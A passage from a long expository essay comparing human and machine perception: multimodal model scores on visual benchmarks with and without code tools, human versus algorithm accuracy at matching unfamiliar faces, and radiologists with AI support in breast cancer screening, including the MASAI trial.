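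Tiredness or wandering attention would not explain the kinds of mistakes the models made. Their counts fell further below the true number as scenes became more crowded. Three tasks required an ordered list of what lies along a path. No answer was entirely correct, and most went wrong within the first step or two. At its higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 almost always answered "none" when asked which parts of two panels differed.

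When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per picture increased nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, the model did no better with the picture than without it.

According to the argument from human limits, machines should do best where people fail through lapses or poor memory. These tasks strain attention and visual memory, yet people coped with them and the models did not. Being free of human weaknesses helps a model little if it can't extract the relevant detail.

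### What a code tool changes

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly during 2026. The news site ProPakistani published a table from the launch of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.7% for Kimi K3 and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. These appear to be a developer's own figures, not independent test results, and several of BabyVision's creators worked at Moonshot. The highest score is within four points of the adults' 94.1%, but all four models could run Python code, and the adults had no such help.

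With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, measure it, or separate the colours and run a standard routine to count the patches. Some of these operations let the model see more detail, while others do the counting for it. The scores alone do not distinguish better vision from help from Python.

Zhang and colleagues used ActiveVision to measure how much it helps models to write and run programs. They tested three coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them do this repeatedly. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% without tools and 50.6% with them. With tools, GPT-5.5 scored 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.7%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out the template and measure it against each candidate. They did much worse at following paths, where one agent solved 10 of the 25 pictures, another solved 3 and the other solved 1. None of them solved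 any of the pictures of tangled loops.

One failure shows why code did not help more. The task was to count the areas enclosed by a network of lines, which the image generator had drawn over cobblestones. For a connected network with *V* junctions and *E* lines between them, the number of enclosed areas is *E* − *V* + 1. The network had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so it enclosed 10 areas. The agent used the right formula, but its program failed to distinguish the network from cracks between the stones and found only 67 lines and 56 junctions, so the agent answered 12.

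In another case, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path through a maze. A person glancing at the route the program had marked on the picture would have noticed the error, but the agent accepted it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools shift the difficulty from seeing the picture to checking the program. This is plausible for these examples, though a better image-processing program would leave less to check. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes and cost roughly $3 to $8 per picture.

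Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision and 50.6% on ActiveVision, with code available on both, while people scored about 94% and 96%. Different testers ran the two tests, probably with different harnesses, so the model's 40-point drop may partly reflect how it was tested. BabyVision's questions had also been public for months, and Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 similar ones for training models. Still, people did about equally well on both tests, as they had on old and new ImageNet photographs, while the model did much worse on ActiveVision.

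A recorded tool call does not show that the tool was responsible for the answer. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two openly available agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on photographs, text, charts and mathematics. In one case, an agent asked to identify the material of a glove wrote a program that only reloaded the same picture, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on the first try.

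Guo and colleagues took the problems each agent had solved with tools and checked whether the same agent could solve them when told not to use tools, or whether a similar model trained without tools could. At least one of the two succeeded on 93% of DeepEyesV2's problems and 96% of Thyme's. Counting a success by either one makes tools look somewhat less useful than they were, and both agents were much weaker than the leading models. But tools clearly mattered on ActiveVision, where Fable 5 solved 43 pictures with them and three without.

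Whether such a score counts as perception depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who needs to count sheep in aerial photographs cares only whether the whole system gets the number right, and may reasonably treat the code as part of the machine's perception. The score without tools is the one to use for finding out what the model itself can extract from a picture. Enlarging a corner of the picture is a borderline case, because a person can do much the same by leaning closer. The argument from human limits concerns machines in general, so a model with Python is fair evidence for it, but the people should then have comparable help, such as a pencil to tick off what they have counted.

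### Where the best model reaches people and where it trails

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Later that month, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other general-purpose models on 34 visual abilities, using 55 existing tests. The paper gives human scores for only 16 of the abilities, taken from earlier reports on those tests. Astra scored higher than people on five of them and lower on the other 11. The table shows results for 11 of these 16 abilities.

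| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 | +13.8 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | +3.5 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 | +0.2 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | +0.1 |
| Scientific reasoning | 86.8 | 88.6 | −1.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or several views | 89.6 | 94.1 | −4.5 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 87.0 | −5.9 |
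| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 | −10.4 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | −11.3 |
| Locating a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 | −21.2 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | −21.9 |

Astra's largest lead in the table is in mathematics, where people's scores depend on schooling as well as eyesight. Its leads in reading text and in two-dimensional spatial reasoning are small enough to count as ties. The largest deficit is in visual recognition. Specialist programs had beaten Karpathy on ImageNet years before, but this score probably covers more than naming the main object in a photograph, because one of the specialist systems that Rasheed and colleagues use for comparison was designed to search pictures for small details.

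Different researchers measured the human figures on different groups of people under different conditions, so a gap of two or three points could easily reflect who took part. Rasheed and colleagues favoured hard tests on which models still had room to improve, so the table is a better guide to what remains difficult than to how well Astra would do on everyday pictures.

Astra improved on some abilities with more reasoning or with tools. More reasoning brought it to the human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, and it counted better when it used tools to point to each object before adding them up. The tools raised the cost by at most about a fifth, whereas extra reasoning could multiply it by as much as thirteen, sometimes for only a small gain.

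### One model with two counting scores

Astra's 82.7% for counting is about 11 points below the human score. In another 2026 test, HumanSightBench, the same model got 27.5% of the counting questions right. Both figures can be accurate, because the researchers chose their questions in very different ways.

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about text, charts, shapes, colours, directions and quantities. Three ordinary adults independently checked each question. They had 60 seconds to answer and could zoom in on the picture but not alter it. A question normally entered the test only if all three answered correctly, although one that failed because of a single person's slip could return after a further check. Su and colleagues also removed questions that could be answered without the picture and those that models had already mastered.

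Astra had the best overall score, 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with 63.9%. A question counted as solved if any of three tries succeeded. A solved question may have one, two or three correct tries, so Astra's average on a single try must lie between about 22% (a third of 65.6%) and 65.6%. For counting, its range is about 9% to 27.5%. The scoring rule favours the models, because they needed only one correct answer in three attempts, while a question was included only if all three people answered it correctly.

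The choice of questions greatly lowers the model's score. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly. If the researchers then discard 761 of those 827 questions and keep all 173 that it missed, 239 remain, of which it can answer 66. The same model's score has fallen from 82.7% to 27.6%.

More generally, let *a* be the model's original score, *r* the share of its correct answers that screening removes, and *q* the share of its mistakes that screening removes. Its new score is

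*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)].

The score falls whenever *r* is larger than *q*. Screening alone could have lowered Astra's score from 82.7% to 27.5% only if it removed about 92% of the questions Astra could answer and none of the questions it could not. Screening with other models is unlikely to be that precise, so selection probably explains only part of the drop, and many of the questions must have been harder to begin with. Su and colleagues do not disclose which models they used for screening, what counted as mastery or how many questions they removed, so nobody can calculate how much each factor contributed.

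The unanimity rule also widens the gap, by raising the apparent human score. People scored 94.0% on counting in the figures that Rasheed and colleagues used. In HumanSightBench they appear to be perfect, because the rule excluded most of the questions they got wrong. But a question that each person has an 80% chance of answering correctly would still pass three reviewers about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so three new people would probably miss some of the questions. Su and colleagues rightly give no overall human score. Assuming a score of 100% would turn a gap of 11 points into one of more than 72, and much of the increase could come from how the questions were chosen.

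The contrast is similar for reading text, where Astra scored 98.1% in the tests that Rasheed and colleagues used, level with people, and 58.0% in HumanSightBench. However, its scores for telling similar things apart were close, at 86.1% and 83.4%. Evidently, either screening affected some abilities more than others, or the questions differed more in some areas than in others.

The selection of questions also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 37.2% on HumanSightBench, while Astra scored 65.6%. On the 25 line-tracing questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% and Astra 84%. Some of this difference probably reflects very rapid progress. But if Su and colleagues screened the questions with older models, they would have kept the ones those models did worst on, which would exaggerate the advantage of any newer model with different weaknesses.

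A set of questions chosen this way can't show how often a model fails in everyday use, but it can show that the failures exist and what they look like. Each question that Astra failed had passed checks for a single clear answer, ordinary adults had solved it within a minute, and Astra had three chances. In one question, the models had to copy the word in a comic-book speech bubble, which was "cirto". Astra answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times, apparently because the picture led it to expect that word. In another, it judged that a fox looking to the left was looking at the viewer.

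A few questions are arguably not easy for people. In one, the task was to count the rings of a particular colour, and the answer was 106. Someone counting them one by one would have to count nearly two a second to finish within the minute, unless the arrangement allowed a shortcut. Astra's answers of 56, 78 and 121 were all wrong.

The failures also extend beyond one company's model. In an earlier round of testing, a slightly different set of eight models all failed 461 of the questions on every try, including about 62% of the counting questions. Screening would tend to concentrate such questions, and a few may have wrong answers in the key, since Su and colleagues do not report checking the AI model's marking by hand. Screening is less of a concern with ActiveVision. Zhang and colleagues chose types of task they expected to defeat models, but they sampled the pictures from each type, and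 the models they tested still failed about nine in ten or more.

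## Matching unfamiliar faces

Most adults could count the sheep or follow the cable in the tests that leading models failed in 2026, but they are worse at checking a stranger against a passport photograph, and probably don't expect to be. People recognise friends and relatives very well but make many mistakes when deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger. By 2017, specialist models had matched trained examiners at this task, at least on reasonably clear photographs.

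### Friends and strangers

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave twenty British students a shuffled pack of forty photographs, twenty each of two Dutch celebrities they did not know. The students had to put all the pictures of each person in one pile, with no time limit. They made a median of 7.5 piles. One made sixteen, and none made the correct two. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities then sorted the same pack, almost all of them perfectly. So the pictures contained enough information to sort them correctly, but only people who already knew the faces could use it.

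The students rarely put the two women in the same pile. Their usual mistake was to sort photos of one woman into several piles, because they did not expect lighting, camera, expression and age to change a face's appearance so much.

People also struggle with more uniform pictures. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999) took faces from high-quality video and asked people to find each one in a line-up of photographs. *Super-recognisers in Action*, a later study that reused the pictures, describes line-ups of ten similar-looking men facing the camera, with the man from the video turned 30 degrees away. When he was present in only half of the line-ups, people did poorly, and they did worse when his expression or viewpoint differed from the photograph. They still made many errors when he was always present. Replaying a short clip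 as often as they liked helped only slightly. People relied mainly on the outer parts of the face, such as the hair, which can easily change.

People can recognise familiar faces even in very bad pictures. In *Face recognition in poor-quality video*, Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999) tested people on security footage. Those who knew the people in it did well, while police officers with experience in forensic identification did as badly as other strangers. Hiding the body or gait made little difference to those who knew them, but hiding the head made them do much worse, so they were recognising faces.

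Jenkins and colleagues suggest why people overrate their skill with strangers' faces. People who know a face easily link very different pictures of it to one person, so they hardly notice how different the pictures are. People also fail to notice their errors with strangers. A shopkeeper who doesn't recognise yesterday's customer assumes the customer is new, and nobody corrects the mistake. The cues for recognising faces are there, but people don't get the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise.

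### Passport officers

Practice alone does not seem to make people good at matching unfamiliar faces, since even experienced passport officers make errors. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office, where they had worked for an average of more than eight years. All but three had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature.

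Thirty officers checked students who posed as applicants in person. For each student, the officer had ten seconds to look at a photograph, which was either the student's own, taken only a few days earlier, or another student's. Officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was lenient because each false photograph came from a varied group of only 17 students of the same sex, and a real impostor can search much harder for a lookalike.

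In another test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs with no time limit. Together they recognised about 71% of matching pairs as the same person and 89% of mismatched pairs as different people. The officers took much longer than the students but did only slightly better, and only in one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

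Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, so they may learn very little from years of practice. Individual officers differed greatly: some made no errors, while others scored below 70% where guessing would have given 50%. Other research shows that such differences persist when people retake the same test, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for their ability.

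### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

Super-recognisers are people with exceptional face recognition ability and no special training, though *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) found that researchers define the term inconsistently. Forensic examiners are professionals who may spend days or weeks on one comparison, using image-processing tools, and their conclusions can serve as evidence in court. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested both groups and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs. It also tested forensic reviewers, who are trained to make faster, less rigorous comparisons, and two control groups made up of fingerprint examiners and students.

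People rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the algorithms gave similarity scores. Phillips and colleagues calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC requires no cut-off between "same" and "different", being generally cautious does not lower a person's score.

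| Who judged the pairs | Number | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Forensic reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 2 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

In two years, algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The test was small, with twelve pairs showing the same person and eight showing different people, which makes 12 × 8 = 96 possible comparisons between the two kinds of pair. The best algorithm's AUC was 0.03 higher than the median examiner's, a lead of about three comparisons. Rating a single different-person pair above all twelve same-person pairs lowers the AUC by 12/96, or 0.125, about four times that lead.

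Scores varied widely within each group. At least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recogniser did worse than the median student, while every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. The best algorithm beat 73% of the people in the three specialist groups combined, but 35% of examiners and 23% of super-recognisers beat it. Some of this variation must be luck, because the test had only 20 pairs. The differences between the three specialist groups were not statistically significant. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler and colleagues (2023) found that seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test, examiners 90% and students 82%. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could also have been chance.

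The conditions favoured the specialists, who had three months and could use image-processing software, while students took the test in one session. So the best algorithm did as well as examiners working much as they do in real cases, which is a demanding human benchmark. The pairs were chosen to be hard. Twelve came from a set that good students had misjudged, and eight from a set on which algorithms from 2006 had failed completely. An AUC on such pairs is useful for ranking people and algorithms, but does not measure how often either would err in ordinary work.

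Examiners were also cautious about expressing certainty, which matters in court. They gave the top same-person rating to only 0.9% of the different-person pairs, or about four judgements in 456. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered towards high confidence.

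The algorithms' rapid progress fits the argument from human limits. Developers often train them on millions of labelled pictures of thousands of people. The labels provide the feedback that passport officers lack, and the training data include many different pictures of the same face.

### The gain from pooling judgements

Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings of randomly chosen members of each group. The median AUC was 0.98 for pairs of super-recognisers and 1.0 for groups of three. Groups of four examiners also reached 1.0. Groups of ten students reached 0.88, far above the 0.68 of a typical student but below a typical examiner alone.

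Shared bias is probably one reason the pooled students did worse than the examiners, since averaging does not remove it. Researchers had chosen many of the pairs because students got them wrong, so misleading resemblances would have made most students err in the same direction.

An examiner paired with the best algorithm also reached a median of 1.0, significantly better than a pair of examiners. Pairing an examiner with the 2015 algorithm was no better than the examiner alone. Phillips and colleagues infer that people and algorithms have different weaknesses, so each can offset some of the other's errors. Since 1.0 is the highest possible score, the test could not show whether larger teams would have done better.

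These gains came from averaging judgements that people and algorithms had made separately. Showing a person the machine's answer first is riskier. In the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people saw pairs of faces labelled as a match, a mismatch or inconclusive. They were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was inconclusive. An airport gate operator who sees "match" on a screen may therefore catch fewer of the machine's mistakes than one would expect from Phillips and colleagues' averages.

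### Searching millions of photographs

The algorithms of 2017 are long out of date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests newer ones. NIST (2020) explains that developers cannot use most of the test pictures for training or testing. Memorised answers are therefore less of a worry than with public benchmarks. In NIST's one-to-many test, an algorithm compares a new photograph with a whole database. A miss occurs when the person is in the database but the search does not return them with a high enough similarity score. A false alarm occurs when the person is not in the database but someone else's picture scores high enough to count as a match.

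False alarms are hard to avoid when searching a large database. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among *N* people is then 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *Nf* when that product is small. To keep false alarms to one search in a thousand with 12 million people, *f* must be about one in 12 billion. Real comparisons are not independent, since databases contain relatives and other lookalikes, so this figure is only a rough guide to the accuracy required.

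In 2019 NIST reported that, with good portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a result at a stricter setting, where an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while producing false alarms in 0.1% of searches. In August 2026 the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest tests, including one with 12 million identities. It also claimed more than 40% fewer errors in the visa and border test than with its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, and Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that NIST had suspended testing in 2025 partly to introduce new datasets, so results from before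 and after that change may not be comparable.

No human score exists to compare with these figures, and a direct comparison would make little sense, because someone who spent one second on each of 12 million faces would need 139 days without sleep. The passport officers' 14% false acceptance rate is not a fair substitute, because each false photograph was the most similar one the researchers could find in a small group, while most faces in a national database look nothing like the person being sought.

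### Poor pictures and wrongful arrests

A face-recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. With clear frontal portraits, two pictures of the same person usually score much higher than pictures of different people. Blur, shadow or a turned head distorts or removes detail, so two pictures of the same person may score no higher than pictures of different people who happen to look alike. The operator can then keep the score required for a match high and miss more people, or lower it and get more false alarms. Even in the 2019 tests, this overlap in scores affected at least 5% of images. The right person often came first, but the score was too low to tell a true match from a false one without human review.

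Low error rates on photographs of cooperative subjects do not carry over to surveillance. NIST's earlier *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* used video recorded in places such as concourses and a sports arena, where most people did not know they were being filmed. Unlike people posing for a passport photograph, they did not stop, face the lens or wait for better light.

Some people may still do better than machines in such conditions. The psychologist James Dunn said in Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023) that algorithms worked very well at border gates, but super-recognisers were more accurate at finding one person in a low-resolution picture of a crowd. The article gives no scores to support this, and algorithms may have improved in the three years since.

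Police often use face recognition to produce a list of candidates for a person to review. Reviewing the list is harder than spotting an ordinary impostor, because the software has picked the closest lookalikes from a large database. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this task with real passport photographs. Untrained people made errors on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better. A poor reviewer can therefore make the whole system inaccurate even when the algorithm is excellent. Careful selection of reviewers would help, since on a similar test Towler and colleagues' super-recognisers scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%.

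The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. We can't calculate an error rate from these nine cases without knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes went undetected. In Woodruff's case, people also failed to act on plainly visible evidence, so better software would have solved only part of the problem.

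### Differences between demographic groups

A system normally uses the same similarity threshold for everyone, but error rates at that threshold can vary widely between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of border photographs of about 350,000 people, grouped by sex and region of birth. In its examples, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. In another example the gap was no more than threefold, so the larger gaps are not inevitable.

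These ratios depend partly on the size of each group in the database, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The database contained about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. A rough correction for group size would reduce the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raise the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. This assumes that nearly all false matches fell within a person's own group and that each group had a similar number of pictures per person.

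People have biases of this kind too. In *The flip side of the other-race coin*, white and East Asian participants sorted 40 photographs of two people, much as Jenkins and colleagues' students had done, and thought the photographs showed more people when the faces were of the other race. According to Dunn, white super-recognisers who are not very familiar with Black faces recognise them better than the average person does, but less well than they recognise white faces.

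These results don't show whether people or machines are more biased, because the sorting experiments mainly show people mistaking one person for several, while NIST's ratios concern algorithms mistaking different people for the same person. Experience seems to affect bias in people, at least. Dunn says that students of Asian descent who grew up in mostly white Australian communities recognise white and Asian faces equally well.

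## Finding disease in medical images

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, learn to see things that other people can't. Training makes a large difference with medical images, whereas experienced passport officers were hardly better than students at matching strangers' faces. Untrained people judge mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, no better than chance even with unlimited time, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. Yet radiologists overlook some plainly visible things and often disagree about the same scan.

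### What radiologists see in half a second

Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, found that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after viewing them for half a second. According to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), the radiologists averaged about 20 years' experience and could identify abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many normal mammograms they called abnormal.

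Researchers report both sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader clears. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have breast cancer. A radiologist who recalls 8 of those 10 for further tests, along with 99 of the 990 healthy women, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Only 8 of the 107 women recalled have cancer. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99% of these women but would find no cancers.

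A reader can always raise sensitivity at the cost of specificity by flagging more scans. To measure skill separately from this choice, psychologists use d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the radiologists' d′ after half a second was about 1. At that level, a radiologist who caught 75% of the abnormal mammograms would also flag about 37% of the normal ones, which is better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a diagnosis.

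Cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope, can also detect some abnormalities at a glance. In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) showed mammograms to 55 radiologists and cervical smear images to 38 cytologists for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Both groups did better than chance at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

Radiologists seem to be responding to something other than a visible lump, possibly the overall texture of the tissue. In the 2016 experiments, they could often identify cancer cases from a picture of the opposite breast, but they were at chance when asked to locate the abnormality. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists older mammograms of women who later developed cancer. The radiologists picked up signs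 of abnormality in pictures that the original readers had called normal. If texture is the cue, machines can use it too. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, computer measurements of the whole picture could predict how radiologists first judged it.

In other images, radiologists can locate an abnormality at a glance. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, lung nodules (small round spots on a chest X-ray) drew radiologists' attention within 200 milliseconds. Radiologists detected 64% of the nodules, while untrained people detected 49%.

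First impressions probably also guide the slower search that follows. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing a mammogram. Inexperienced readers, by contrast, have to examine most of the picture. This is similar to Herbert Simon's idea of intuition as recognition.

### Missing what is in plain view

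People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something obvious but unrelated to it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting passes in a ball game missed a person in a gorilla costume walking through the middle of it. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) tested experts by asking 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at the spot.

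The radiologists looked at the gorilla, but their attention was on finding nodules. Expertise seems to offer little protection against such misses. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) combined 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were even more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They see this as a likely sign of skill, because experts learn to filter out what doesn't matter. That filtering becomes dangerous when the unexpected item does matter, such as a tumour in another organ.

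An image-recognition program normally applies the same operations to every part of a scan, so it need not have this bottleneck. But a program that can report only nodules would not report the gorilla either. This limit comes from its training and its list of possible answers, so more attention would not remove it.

### Rare targets and disagreeing readers

Radiologists who screen healthy people look at well over a hundred normal mammograms for every cancer, and this rarity makes cancers easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found a similar effect in radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers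 in a test where half of the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work.

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, because almost every quick "no" turns out to be right. They also demand stronger evidence before saying "yes", which is partly rational. If a proportion *p* of pictures contain a target, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule is to say "yes" only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a target as without one. That ratio is 1 when half of the pictures contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. In cancer screening, though, missing a tumour is much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so demanding stronger evidence can lead to avoidable deaths.

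A program's threshold stays where its developers set it, even after a thousand normal scans in a row. Rarity still affects programs, because they have few examples of a rare disease to learn from.

Radiologists also disagree with one another. In *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994), Joann Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Individual radiologists would have sent between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer for immediate further tests, and between 11% and 65% of the women without it. The wide range for women without cancer suggests that much of the disagreement came from how cautious each radiologist was, not how well they saw.

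Individual radiologists are also inconsistent, at least about first impressions. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, each time after a half-second glimpse. The median agreement between a radiologist's two sets of ratings was 0.478, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between different radiologists was poor. Full readings should be more consistent than glimpses, so these figures probably overstate the inconsistency in ordinary practice.

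A specialist model normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same image file, so it is free of this kind of noise. But it will also repeat any mistake on every similar patient. Two radiologists with different habits may catch each other's errors, which is one reason many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with AI trial, or MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of about equal size and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

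In the other group, a commercial specialist model called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the women in this group were aged 40 to 74, and that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 while two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* says the model also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone.

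The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. They can include tumours that a reader overlooked and tumours that grew later.

| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (calculated) | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
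| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | about 80% (calculated) | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | standard |

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and epocrates gives the specificity and the control group's sensitivity. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* summarises earlier analyses, which found that screening with AI reduced workload and detected 29% more cancers without more false positives.

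The published rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 amounts to about 93 in the control group. If those were the 26.2% of cancers that screening missed, the radiologists found about 262. Adding 29% gives about 338 found with AI. The AI group also had about 82 interval cancers, so its sensitivity was about 338/(338 + 82), or 80%.

The trial was designed to test whether AI support was appreciably worse than double reading, and it showed that it was not. It did not establish the 12% cut in interval cancers that some headlines reported. That figure reflects a difference of about eleven women, and with numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones. These tumours matter most, but the counts are even smaller, so the estimates are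 less certain.

The gain in detection is more certain, but its value to patients is less clear. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, yet only about eleven fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening round would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers in time. Some might never have caused harm, though finding them raises measured sensitivity as much as finding deadly ones.

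The 44% reduction in readings is close to the 50% that would come from having one radiologist read every mammogram, so most women's mammograms had only one human reader. For most women, one radiologist with AI replaced two radiologists, who are a harder standard to match than one. The trial can't show how much of the result came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images, because every woman in the AI group had both.

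Other combinations of people and AI have done less well. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, the physician Eric Topol says that several recent studies of generative AI did not find the expected gains from pairing it with doctors. His co-author Pranav Rajpurkar adds that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. MASAI used the program to decide how many people should read each scan. This separate role may partly explain the trial's success.

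### General models on difficult scans

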